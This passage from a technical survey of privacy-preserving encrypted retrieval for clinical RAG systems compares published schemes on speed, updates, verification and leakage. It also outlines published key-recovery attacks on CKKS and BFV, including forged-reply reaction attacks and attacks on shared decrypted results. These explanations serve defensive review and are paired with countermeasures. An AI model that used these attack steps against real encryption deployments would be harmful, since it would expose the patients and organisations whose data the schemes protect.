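| Amora, 8.8 million | Readable | Client | Hidden | 1.77 on 8 cores | 7.45 MB |
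| Tiptoe, 360 million | Readable | Client | Hidden | 2.7 on 45 servers | 57 MiB |
| Wally, 3.2 million | Readable | Client | Noisy counts visible | Up to several minutes | 0.56 MB |
| GoldenRetriever with threshold, 100 | Readable | Server | Hidden | 1,052 on 20 cores | Not reported |
| GoldenRetriever with ranking, 100 | Readable | Server | Hidden | 16,580 on 20 cores | Not reported |

Search time increases most when the server has to select the results under encryption. GoldenRetriever searches the smallest corpus in the table and takes the longest, even though its server can read the documents. Li and colleagues found something similar when they ran four older encrypted schemes on their own 100,000 records. PDQ, which makes all its comparisons under encryption, took 4,107 seconds. Two others took about 2,000 seconds each because their servers exchange many messages to rank the records,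 and the fourth took 166 seconds.

PRAG's 1.29 seconds seems to contradict this, but the figure is hard to interpret because Li and colleagues don't explain how the server follows a graph's links from encrypted scores. It may also leave out the time the client's language model needs to rewrite the question. If the client uses the same 32-billion-parameter model for rewriting as for answers, the rewriting alone would probably take longer than 1.29 seconds on their test machine.

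Encrypting the corpus adds less time when the server only has to multiply, as EMVP shows, but it does add storage and traffic. Protecting the corpus from the client as well adds further overhead. In Wang and colleagues' tests, PANTHER needed 253 MB of traffic per question to come close to the accuracy Amora reached with 7.45 MB. They left out the part of PANTHER's traffic that protects the database.

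Hiding the access pattern takes more computation as the corpus grows. Isozaki and colleagues also searched 222,049 face vectors by scoring every one under encryption, which reveals no access pattern. With 128 coordinates per vector, this took 7 seconds on one graphics processor, including an encrypted yes-or-no decision for each face. They estimate, by extrapolating from an earlier system, that doing the same with 1.39 billion vectors would need about 1,100 graphics processors.

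Using a graphics processor sped up unencrypted search in the benchmark from 48.7 to 91.2 questions per second but slowed EMVP from 12.0 to 6.6. EMVP's 91 GB of encrypted data don't fit in the processor's 32 GB of memory, so the system has to transfer the clusters over a slower connection for each question. BNTM's speed hardly changed, because decoding on the client takes most of its time.

Careful programming can affect search time as much as the choice of encryption scheme. Isozaki and colleagues cut one search from 16.7 to 3.1 seconds without weakening the encryption, mainly by reading the disk with many threads, reusing the shortened question and avoiding needless copies. A fivefold difference in speed between two papers may therefore be due more to programming than to cryptography.

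### Changing the corpus

A clinic adds notes every day and sometimes has to delete them, but the benchmark measures only the first build of the index. For 100,000 passages, clustering takes 10.5 seconds and EMVP's encryption takes another 11.3 seconds. Encryption time grows in proportion to the number of passages, so encrypting the full collection should take about 17 minutes. Clustering time grows faster because the number of clusters to compare also increases. On the same machine, clustering the full collection would take over two hours, making it the larger part of a rebuild.

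Small changes are awkward under CKKS. Isozaki and colleagues' layout spreads each vector across all the ciphertexts of its block, so the simplest way to add one note is to replace the whole block, about 420 MB for 128 coordinates. A clinic would do better to collect new notes on its own computer, search them there, and occasionally upload a full block.

PRAG is the only encrypted system here with published insertion times. Inserting a record takes a few milliseconds, probably excluding network delay. To delete a record, the server marks it as deleted but keeps its ciphertext, because searches may still need to pass through it. If the law requires the clinic to erase a patient's data, marking the record is unlikely to be enough, and the clinic would have to rebuild that part of the index.

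Systems with a readable corpus can instead require large downloads. An Amora client first downloads 476 MB of data computed from the corpus. For a clinical reference with 10,000 subscribers, these first downloads would total almost 5 TB, and the publisher would have to resend the affected parts to every subscriber after each edit.

### Serving many people

Mu and colleagues say homomorphic encryption becomes a bottleneck when a large database receives many queries at once. Most published tests run one query at a time, so the effect of simultaneous queries has to be calculated. If 500 doctors in a hospital group each asked ten questions an hour, the system would receive about 1.4 queries per second. One ordinary server could handle many times that load.

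EMVP's server could also keep up with the computing. Its benchmark throughput includes the client's decoding, which in practice would happen on 500 separate computers. But the server would have to send about 175 MB every second, enough to fill a 1.4-gigabit connection. Isozaki and colleagues' system takes six seconds per question, so the group would need at least nine graphics processors, and more for the busy hours.

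Sharing work between questions would lower these numbers. When Wang and colleagues answered a client's simultaneous requests one by one instead of together, computing time on MS MARCO rose from about 1.6 to 3.0 seconds. In Asi and colleagues' tests, Wally reached 7 to 29 times Tiptoe's simulated throughput, but with batches of 500,000 queries, more than a hospital group could gather.

Isozaki and colleagues propose scoring many questions against each cluster while it is loaded and keeping the most popular clusters permanently in the graphics processor's memory, but they have built neither. The server would identify the popular clusters from its record of which ones clients open. It can also use that record to learn how the corpus is arranged.

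## Why is it hard to verify that such a system keeps data private?

The clinic may want to know whether the provider's server computed a search result correctly, and whether it learned more than the provider has disclosed. The client can check correctness from the reply, because a wrong result differs from the right one. But it can't tell from the reply what the server learned, because a server that copies every request and analyses the copies for a year sends back the same ciphertexts as one that deletes them at once.

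### Checking the arithmetic

The client could recompute every score, but then it wouldn't need the server. Freivalds' algorithm, a method from 1979 for verifying matrix products, takes much less work. Suppose the server holds a matrix $M$ and has to multiply it by the client's vector $q$:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad q=\begin{pmatrix}5\\2\end{pmatrix},\qquad Mq=\begin{pmatrix}12\\23\end{pmatrix}.$$

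Before uploading $M$, the client picks secret random weights, say 3 and 7, and uses them to add up the rows: $3\cdot(2,1)+7\cdot(3,4)=(27,31)$. It keeps this one row. When the reply $(12,23)$ arrives, the client compares two numbers:

$$27\cdot5+31\cdot2=197,\qquad 3\cdot12+7\cdot23=197.$$

The two numbers match, so the client accepts. For the wrong reply $(12,24)$, the second number would be 204 and the client would reject. The wrong reply $(19,20)$ would pass because its errors of 7 and −3 cancel under these weights, but the server doesn't know the weights. If the arithmetic is modulo a large prime $p$, any given wrong reply passes with probability at most $1/p$.

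BNTM, one of the encrypted schemes in the benchmark by Kermarrec and colleagues, includes this check as an option. They run three trials per question, so a wrong answer passes with probability at most $2^{-128}$. On the collection of 100,000 passages, the check raises the average time from 43 to 61 milliseconds. They leave it off by default because they assume the server follows the protocol.

That increase is a poor guide to a real deployment. Each trial in the benchmark rereads the cluster's matrix, but in practice the matrix is on the server, and a client with its own copy could compute the scores itself. The client would have to prepare the weighted rows in advance, as in the example. For 8.8 million passages, three rows per cluster would take about 73 MB, and the check would probably be much faster than in the benchmark.

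Kermarrec and colleagues suggest saving time by checking only a random sample of questions. If the client checks one in ten, a single forged answer has a 90% chance of passing, but the chance that 50 forged answers all pass is only about 0.5%. In *Sublinear-Overhead Secure Linear Algebra on a Dishonest Server*, Braverman and Newman (2025) propose hiding rows of zeros in the matrix and checking that their scores come back as zero. This catches a server that corrupts every score, but usually misses one that changes a single score. With ten zero rows among 3,000 real ones, changing one row at random would hit a zero row only about once in 300 attempts.

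These checks cover only the scores. The client needs a separate check, such as a stored hash of each note, to confirm that the text it fetches later is genuine.

### Checking the whole search

In BNTM the client ranks the scores itself. If the servers choose the results, the check has to cover that choice as well. Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Practical and Verifiable Encrypted Vector Search for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe a system called VeriANN that does this with two servers. Its index sorts vectors into buckets so that similar vectors often share one. A search works roughly as follows:

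1. Before any searches, someone publishes a Merkle root for the encrypted index. This is a single hash, computed by hashing the records, then hashing those hashes together in groups until one remains. Changing any record changes the root.
2. The client sends each server part of a request. Neither part on its own reveals which buckets the client wants.
3. The two servers jointly run an encrypted computation that detects tampering by either of them. It decrypts the buckets, recomputes the Merkle root, counts how often each record appears and selects the $k$ most frequent.
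4. The client receives the record numbers and compares one hash with the published root.

Hui and colleagues report that verification adds little delay, with response times on the order of seconds for corpora of about a million records. A successful check shows that the servers ran the agreed search on the committed index. It doesn't show that the index was complete when someone committed to it, or that the approximate search found the best notes. The privacy guarantee also assumes that the two servers don't collude, and the hash check can't detect collusion.

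In *zkRAG*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) consider a provider that keeps its index secret, so its customers can't tell whether it searched faithfully. In their system, the provider proves, without revealing the index, that its results are consistent with an agreed search method. Such a proof could stop the publisher of the clinical reference from quietly promoting certain articles during a search, but not from copying its customers' questions.

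### What a client's reaction gives away

A correctness check can itself leak information if the server can see whether it failed. Suppose the provider alters every note in one cluster, and the clinic's software retries whenever a fetched note fails its check. The provider can then infer from a retry that the question needed that cluster, even if private information retrieval (PIR) hid the request. Cryptographers call this a selective-failure attack. The client can prevent it by using a check whose outcome doesn't depend on the question. Hui and colleagues designed VeriANN's verification to resist such attacks.

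Isozaki and colleagues' billion-image search would reveal more to a cheating server. Their client decrypts about 1,000 centroid scores and tells the server which 16 are highest. If the server replaced those scores with the coordinates of the encrypted question, the client's answer would reveal which 16 coordinates are largest. A provider that knew the embedding model could compare these with the largest coordinates of its own test questions. The client could avoid this by storing the centroids and choosing the clusters itself. At 256 coordinates each, the 1,000 coarse centroids would take about 1 MB, and the million finer ones about 1 GB.

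Some forged replies can expose the secret key and with it the whole corpus. The client decrypts a pair $(a,c)$ by computing $c-as$, so if the server sends $a=-\Delta$ and $c=0$, the client gets the key $s$ multiplied by the scaling factor $\Delta$. *Danger of using fully homomorphic encryption* (2019) shows that a server can recover a key of the BFV scheme if it sees the decryption of one forged ciphertext. *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2023) points out that the server often already has material it can use in this attack, because the relinearization key contains an encryption of $s^2$.

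The server may not even need to see the decrypted value. Bian, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity*, recover the key just from whether the client accepts each reply. The toy scheme used earlier for PIR, with secret 37, scaling factor 100 and modulus 1,000, shows the idea. The pair $(312,\,545)$ encrypts 0 with an error of 1. The server guesses a secret $u$ and changes the pair to $(312+10,\;545+10u)$, which decrypts to

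$$1+10\,(u-37).$$

If the guess is 37, nothing changes. If the guess is 20, the result is −169, or 831 modulo 1,000, which rounds to 8. A client that accepts only 0 or 1 rejects this result, which reveals to the server that the guess was wrong.

A real key has thousands of coefficients, far too many to guess all at once. Bian and colleagues test them one at a time:

1. The public key is a pair $(a,b)$ with $b=as+e$. The server subtracts $\Delta$ from $a$. The altered pair decrypts to $\Delta s+e$, so it is an encryption of the secret key.
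2. The server uses rotation keys that the client has published to move each coefficient of the secret key into its own slot.
3. It blanks out all slots except one, multiplies that slot by 4 and adds a fresh encryption of zero, so that every forged reply looks new.
4. It returns this ciphertext as a search result. The coefficients are −1, 0 or 1, so the slot now holds −4, 0 or 4. A client that accepts only values between −1 and 1 rejects the reply if the coefficient is not zero. A further reply reveals whether it is 1 or −1.

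For keys with 16,384 coefficients, the attack took about 27,300 replies and 8.4 minutes, and it recovered every key in the tests. Some systems use keys with very few nonzero coefficients. For a key of the same length with 128 nonzero coefficients, testing many coefficients at once reduced the replies needed to 1,469, but the attack then required about 25 minutes of computing.

The attack works only if the client decrypts whatever the server sends, checks that the values are plausible, and reacts in a way the server can see. A search client could easily do this. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so a programmer might well write the client to treat a score of 4 as a transmission error and request the reply again. The attack also needs rotation keys that are common in systems with bootstrapping. A server that only computes dot products may not have them, or may have too little multiplicative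 depth to use them.

If the clinic asked 200 questions a day and the server could test one reply per question, the longer attack would take more than four months and the shorter one about a week. Automatic retries would speed up both. The longer attack would also make the client reject about 60% of its replies, which is easy to notice if someone counts the rejections. Bian and colleagues recommend that the client respond the same way whether or not it accepts a reply, and that it monitor rejections for each key. A client could also verify replies before decrypting them, as in Tremblay Thibault and colleagues' protocol, but Bian and colleagues consider verifiable homomorphic encryption too slow for many practical systems.

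### Proofs, labels and prototypes

Even an honest server may learn more than a buyer expects. A privacy proof limits what the server learns to the output of a leakage function, but that function may omit timing or include the whole access pattern. The proof may also bound a different quantity than a reader expects, as PRAG's theorem about graph links does.

Product descriptions and paper titles are even less precise. "End-to-end" sounds as if it covers everything from the doctor's question to the model's answer, but its meaning varies:

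| Source | What "end-to-end" describes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| *PIR-RAG* | Search and fetching the text | The server can read the corpus |
| Kermarrec and colleagues, on EMVP and BNTM | Encryption of the vectors during the search | The server sees which clusters a question opens |
| Hui and colleagues | Integrity of every step up to the choice of the top $k$ | The language model reads the question and the text |
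| Liang and colleagues, on Pisces | Private retrieval combined with a privately computed model | The model's part needs a separate system |

Kermarrec and colleagues also apply the term to Tiptoe, whose server can read the stored vectors. Their "end-to-end latency" leaves out the network.

The tested program may also differ from the system in the proof. Some differences affect only speed. Kermarrec and colleagues found no public reference code for BNTM, so they wrote their own version and left out a refinement that would make the client faster. Their version of Tiptoe gave the same results as the official program, once that program was adjusted to use the same index. But the server running Isozaki and colleagues' prototype held every vector in readable form, so a customer would need to inspect the finished product to know what its server stores.

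### Parameters nobody has certified

A scheme has 128-bit security if the best known attack on it takes about $2^{128}$ operations. Kermarrec and colleagues aimed for this level with BNTM but could not certify that their parameters reach it. This security level is easy to confuse with the $2^{-128}$ chance of missing a wrong answer, which follows from the mathematics of Freivalds' check and does not measure how well the scheme hides the notes.

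BNTM's secrecy depends on the difficulty of learning parity with noise. An attacker sees a public random matrix $L$ and the values $Lr+s$, where $r$ is a secret vector and $s$ is zero in all but a small fraction $\mu$ of its entries. The values should look random to anyone who doesn't know $r$. Braverman and Newman prove their result under the standard conjecture that, above some threshold size, the time needed to distinguish these values from random numbers grows exponentially with a power of the size. The conjecture doesn't specify the threshold or the power, so the clinic can't use it to determine whether 1,024 columns are enough.

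A simple attack shows why the numbers matter. If $r$ has $n_1$ entries, the attacker picks $n_1$ equations, hopes that none contains an error and solves for $r$. The chance that all are free of errors is about

$$(1-\mu)^{n_1}\approx e^{-\mu n_1}.$$

With 500 entries and errors in 1% of the equations, this attack works about once in 150 attempts. Raising the expected number of attempts to $2^{128}$ would require the error rate times the number of entries, $\mu n_1$, to be about 89, and resisting better attacks may require a larger product. To estimate the security level, a cryptographer would have to run the best known attacks against the exact parameters.

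Parameters for CKKS and BFV have had more scrutiny. Apple, for example, says its landmark search uses BFV parameters that give 128-bit security even against quantum computers. But good parameters protect only against attacks on the encryption itself. Several of the keys that Bian and colleagues recovered met the published guidelines for 128-bit security.

### Sharing decrypted CKKS results

CKKS has a further weakness that doesn't require a forged ciphertext. In the toy scheme, the pair $(127,\,801)$ encrypts 1, and decryption gives $801-127\cdot37=102$ modulo 1,000. An exact scheme rounds this to 100 and returns 1. CKKS keeps the error and returns 1.02. Anyone who has the ciphertext and sees that result can work out

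$$127\,s=801-102=699 \pmod{1{,}000}.$$

Since $127\cdot63=8{,}001$, multiplying both sides by 63 gives $s=37$.

In *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, Li and Micciancio (2021) used this relationship to recover full-size keys, often in seconds. Their attack worked against all the major open-source CKKS libraries they tested. The libraries implemented CKKS correctly, but the usual definition of security did not cover an observer who sees decrypted results. In one of their examples, several hospitals encrypt their records under a common key, and an investigator receives only statistics. The investigator might be able to use the exact values of those statistics to recover the key and read every hospital's records.

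OpenFHE's *Making CKKS More Secure* explains that the key-recovery attack becomes possible when users publish decrypted results or share them with anyone they don't completely trust. A clinic that keeps its scores to itself avoids this attack. But if its software sends the provider an error report containing exact scores, the provider could combine them with the ciphertexts it already holds and recover the key. Error reports might not be part of the system's search protocol, so checking the protocol alone could miss this leak.

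The usual fix is to add random noise to a result before sharing it. *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy* shows how to choose the amount of noise. *Key Recovery Attacks on Approximate Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Worst-Case Noise Flooding Countermeasures* later showed that attackers can still recover keys if the designer bases that amount on a computation's average error instead of its worst-case error.

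When a server adds $n$ unrelated ciphertexts, their errors partly cancel, so the total error grows roughly with $\sqrt n$. Adding a ciphertext to itself doubles the error, so doubling it ten times takes only ten additions but multiplies the error by 1,024. An answer on OpenFHE's forum, *2024/116 and 2024/127 Attacks*, gives a similar explanation for attacks on two exact schemes, BGV and BFV. The library let users declare the number of additions but not how those additions depended on each other.

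The protection therefore depends on the computation the server actually performs. If a clinic later adds a new kind of search under the same key, an earlier security analysis may no longer hold. Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues (2024) describe "a lot of confusion" about how to set up CKKS securely for a particular application. Narasimhan uses OpenFHE's default CKKS mode for demonstrations and says that this mode doesn't provide the protection.

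Repeated queries also weaken the protection, because averaging many results cancels the added noise. *HE-OFT* (2026), which describes a system for jointly fine-tuning a model, estimates that about 500,000 repetitions would be enough to recover the key at the system's noise level. The system's query budgets are of the same order of magnitude.

OpenFHE also stated that exact schemes were unaffected, as most cryptographers then believed. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) reports that researchers later recovered keys from mainstream libraries for exact schemes too. Countermeasures exist, but a security review that predates those attacks may no longer be valid.

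### What attack experiments can show

Researchers often test privacy by simulating an attacker and counting what it recovers. If $G(A)$ is the amount that an attack $A$ recovers, an experiment measures only the best attack the researchers tried:

$$\max_{A\,\in\,\text{attacks tried}} G(A)\;\le\;\max_{\text{all }A} G(A).$$

An attack experiment gives a lower bound on what a server with the same information could learn. Oya and Kerschbaum's keyword attack, for example, seemed weak against three defences until they adapted it to each one. An experiment can also exaggerate the danger if it gives the attacker information that a real provider wouldn't have, such as the topics of 1% of the notes.

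Test results also depend on the questions used. Isozaki and colleagues used held-out images as questions, but a clinic's questions depend on which patients it sees. Doctors may ask about the same patient several times in a week, which helps the server separate real clusters from random decoys. In flu season, the provider might learn a lot about how the respiratory notes relate to each other and very little about the rest. A defence tested on questions unrelated to each other could therefore perform much worse at the clinic.

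A better test would replay a realistic year of questions, including repeats and seasonal changes, against an attacker who knows how the defence works. The clinic could run this test on its own computer with its real query log. But publishing the log so that others could repeat the test would expose the questions the system was supposed to protect.

### What an outsider can check

An outside reviewer can examine several parts of a system without access to the provider's records:

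| What the reviewer examines | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Client code | What the program encrypts, where it keeps the key and how it reacts to errors | Whether the installed program matches the code |
| Data leaving the device | Message sizes, timing and any readable cluster numbers | What the server infers from them |
| Encryption parameters | How much work the best known attacks need | New attacks, forged replies and shared results |
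| Attestation of trusted hardware | Which program a genuine chip loaded | Bugs, memory accesses and stolen signing keys |
| Written leakage statement | Which information the provider admits to receiving | Whether the list is complete |

The reviewer can test some of these claims by asking two very different questions and comparing the messages before the network connection encrypts them. If one question triggers three requests and the other five, the number of requests reveals something about the question, and the leakage statement should disclose this. Identical message counts and sizes for two questions don't prove that every question produces the same pattern. The reviewer should also send the client deliberately damaged replies and see whether it retries, stops or sends an error report.

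A reviewer can check only part of the privacy guarantee of Apple's landmark search. Apple has published its encryption library, security level and privacy parameters. A reviewer can inspect the library and examine what a phone sends. But the guarantee also depends on enough other phones sending fake requests and on the relay company not helping Apple link requests to phones, and the reviewer can't check either condition from one phone.

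An auditor with access to the provider's servers can look for forbidden logs, check who has access and test whether the provider deletes old requests on schedule. Finding a forbidden log proves a violation, but finding none on the inspected machines doesn't prove that no copy exists, because an employee could have copied the requests elsewhere the day before. The clinic is safer if its privacy doesn't depend on deletion, since the auditor then has less to take on trust.

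The clinic should therefore ask for a leakage statement that covers every step, including uploads, updates and error reports. For a system built on BNTM, the statement would list what the provider sees, which is how many notes each cluster holds, which clusters each question opens and when, and which cluster grows after an update. If the client downloads the chosen notes in the ordinary way, the provider also sees which notes they are, and the statement should include this.
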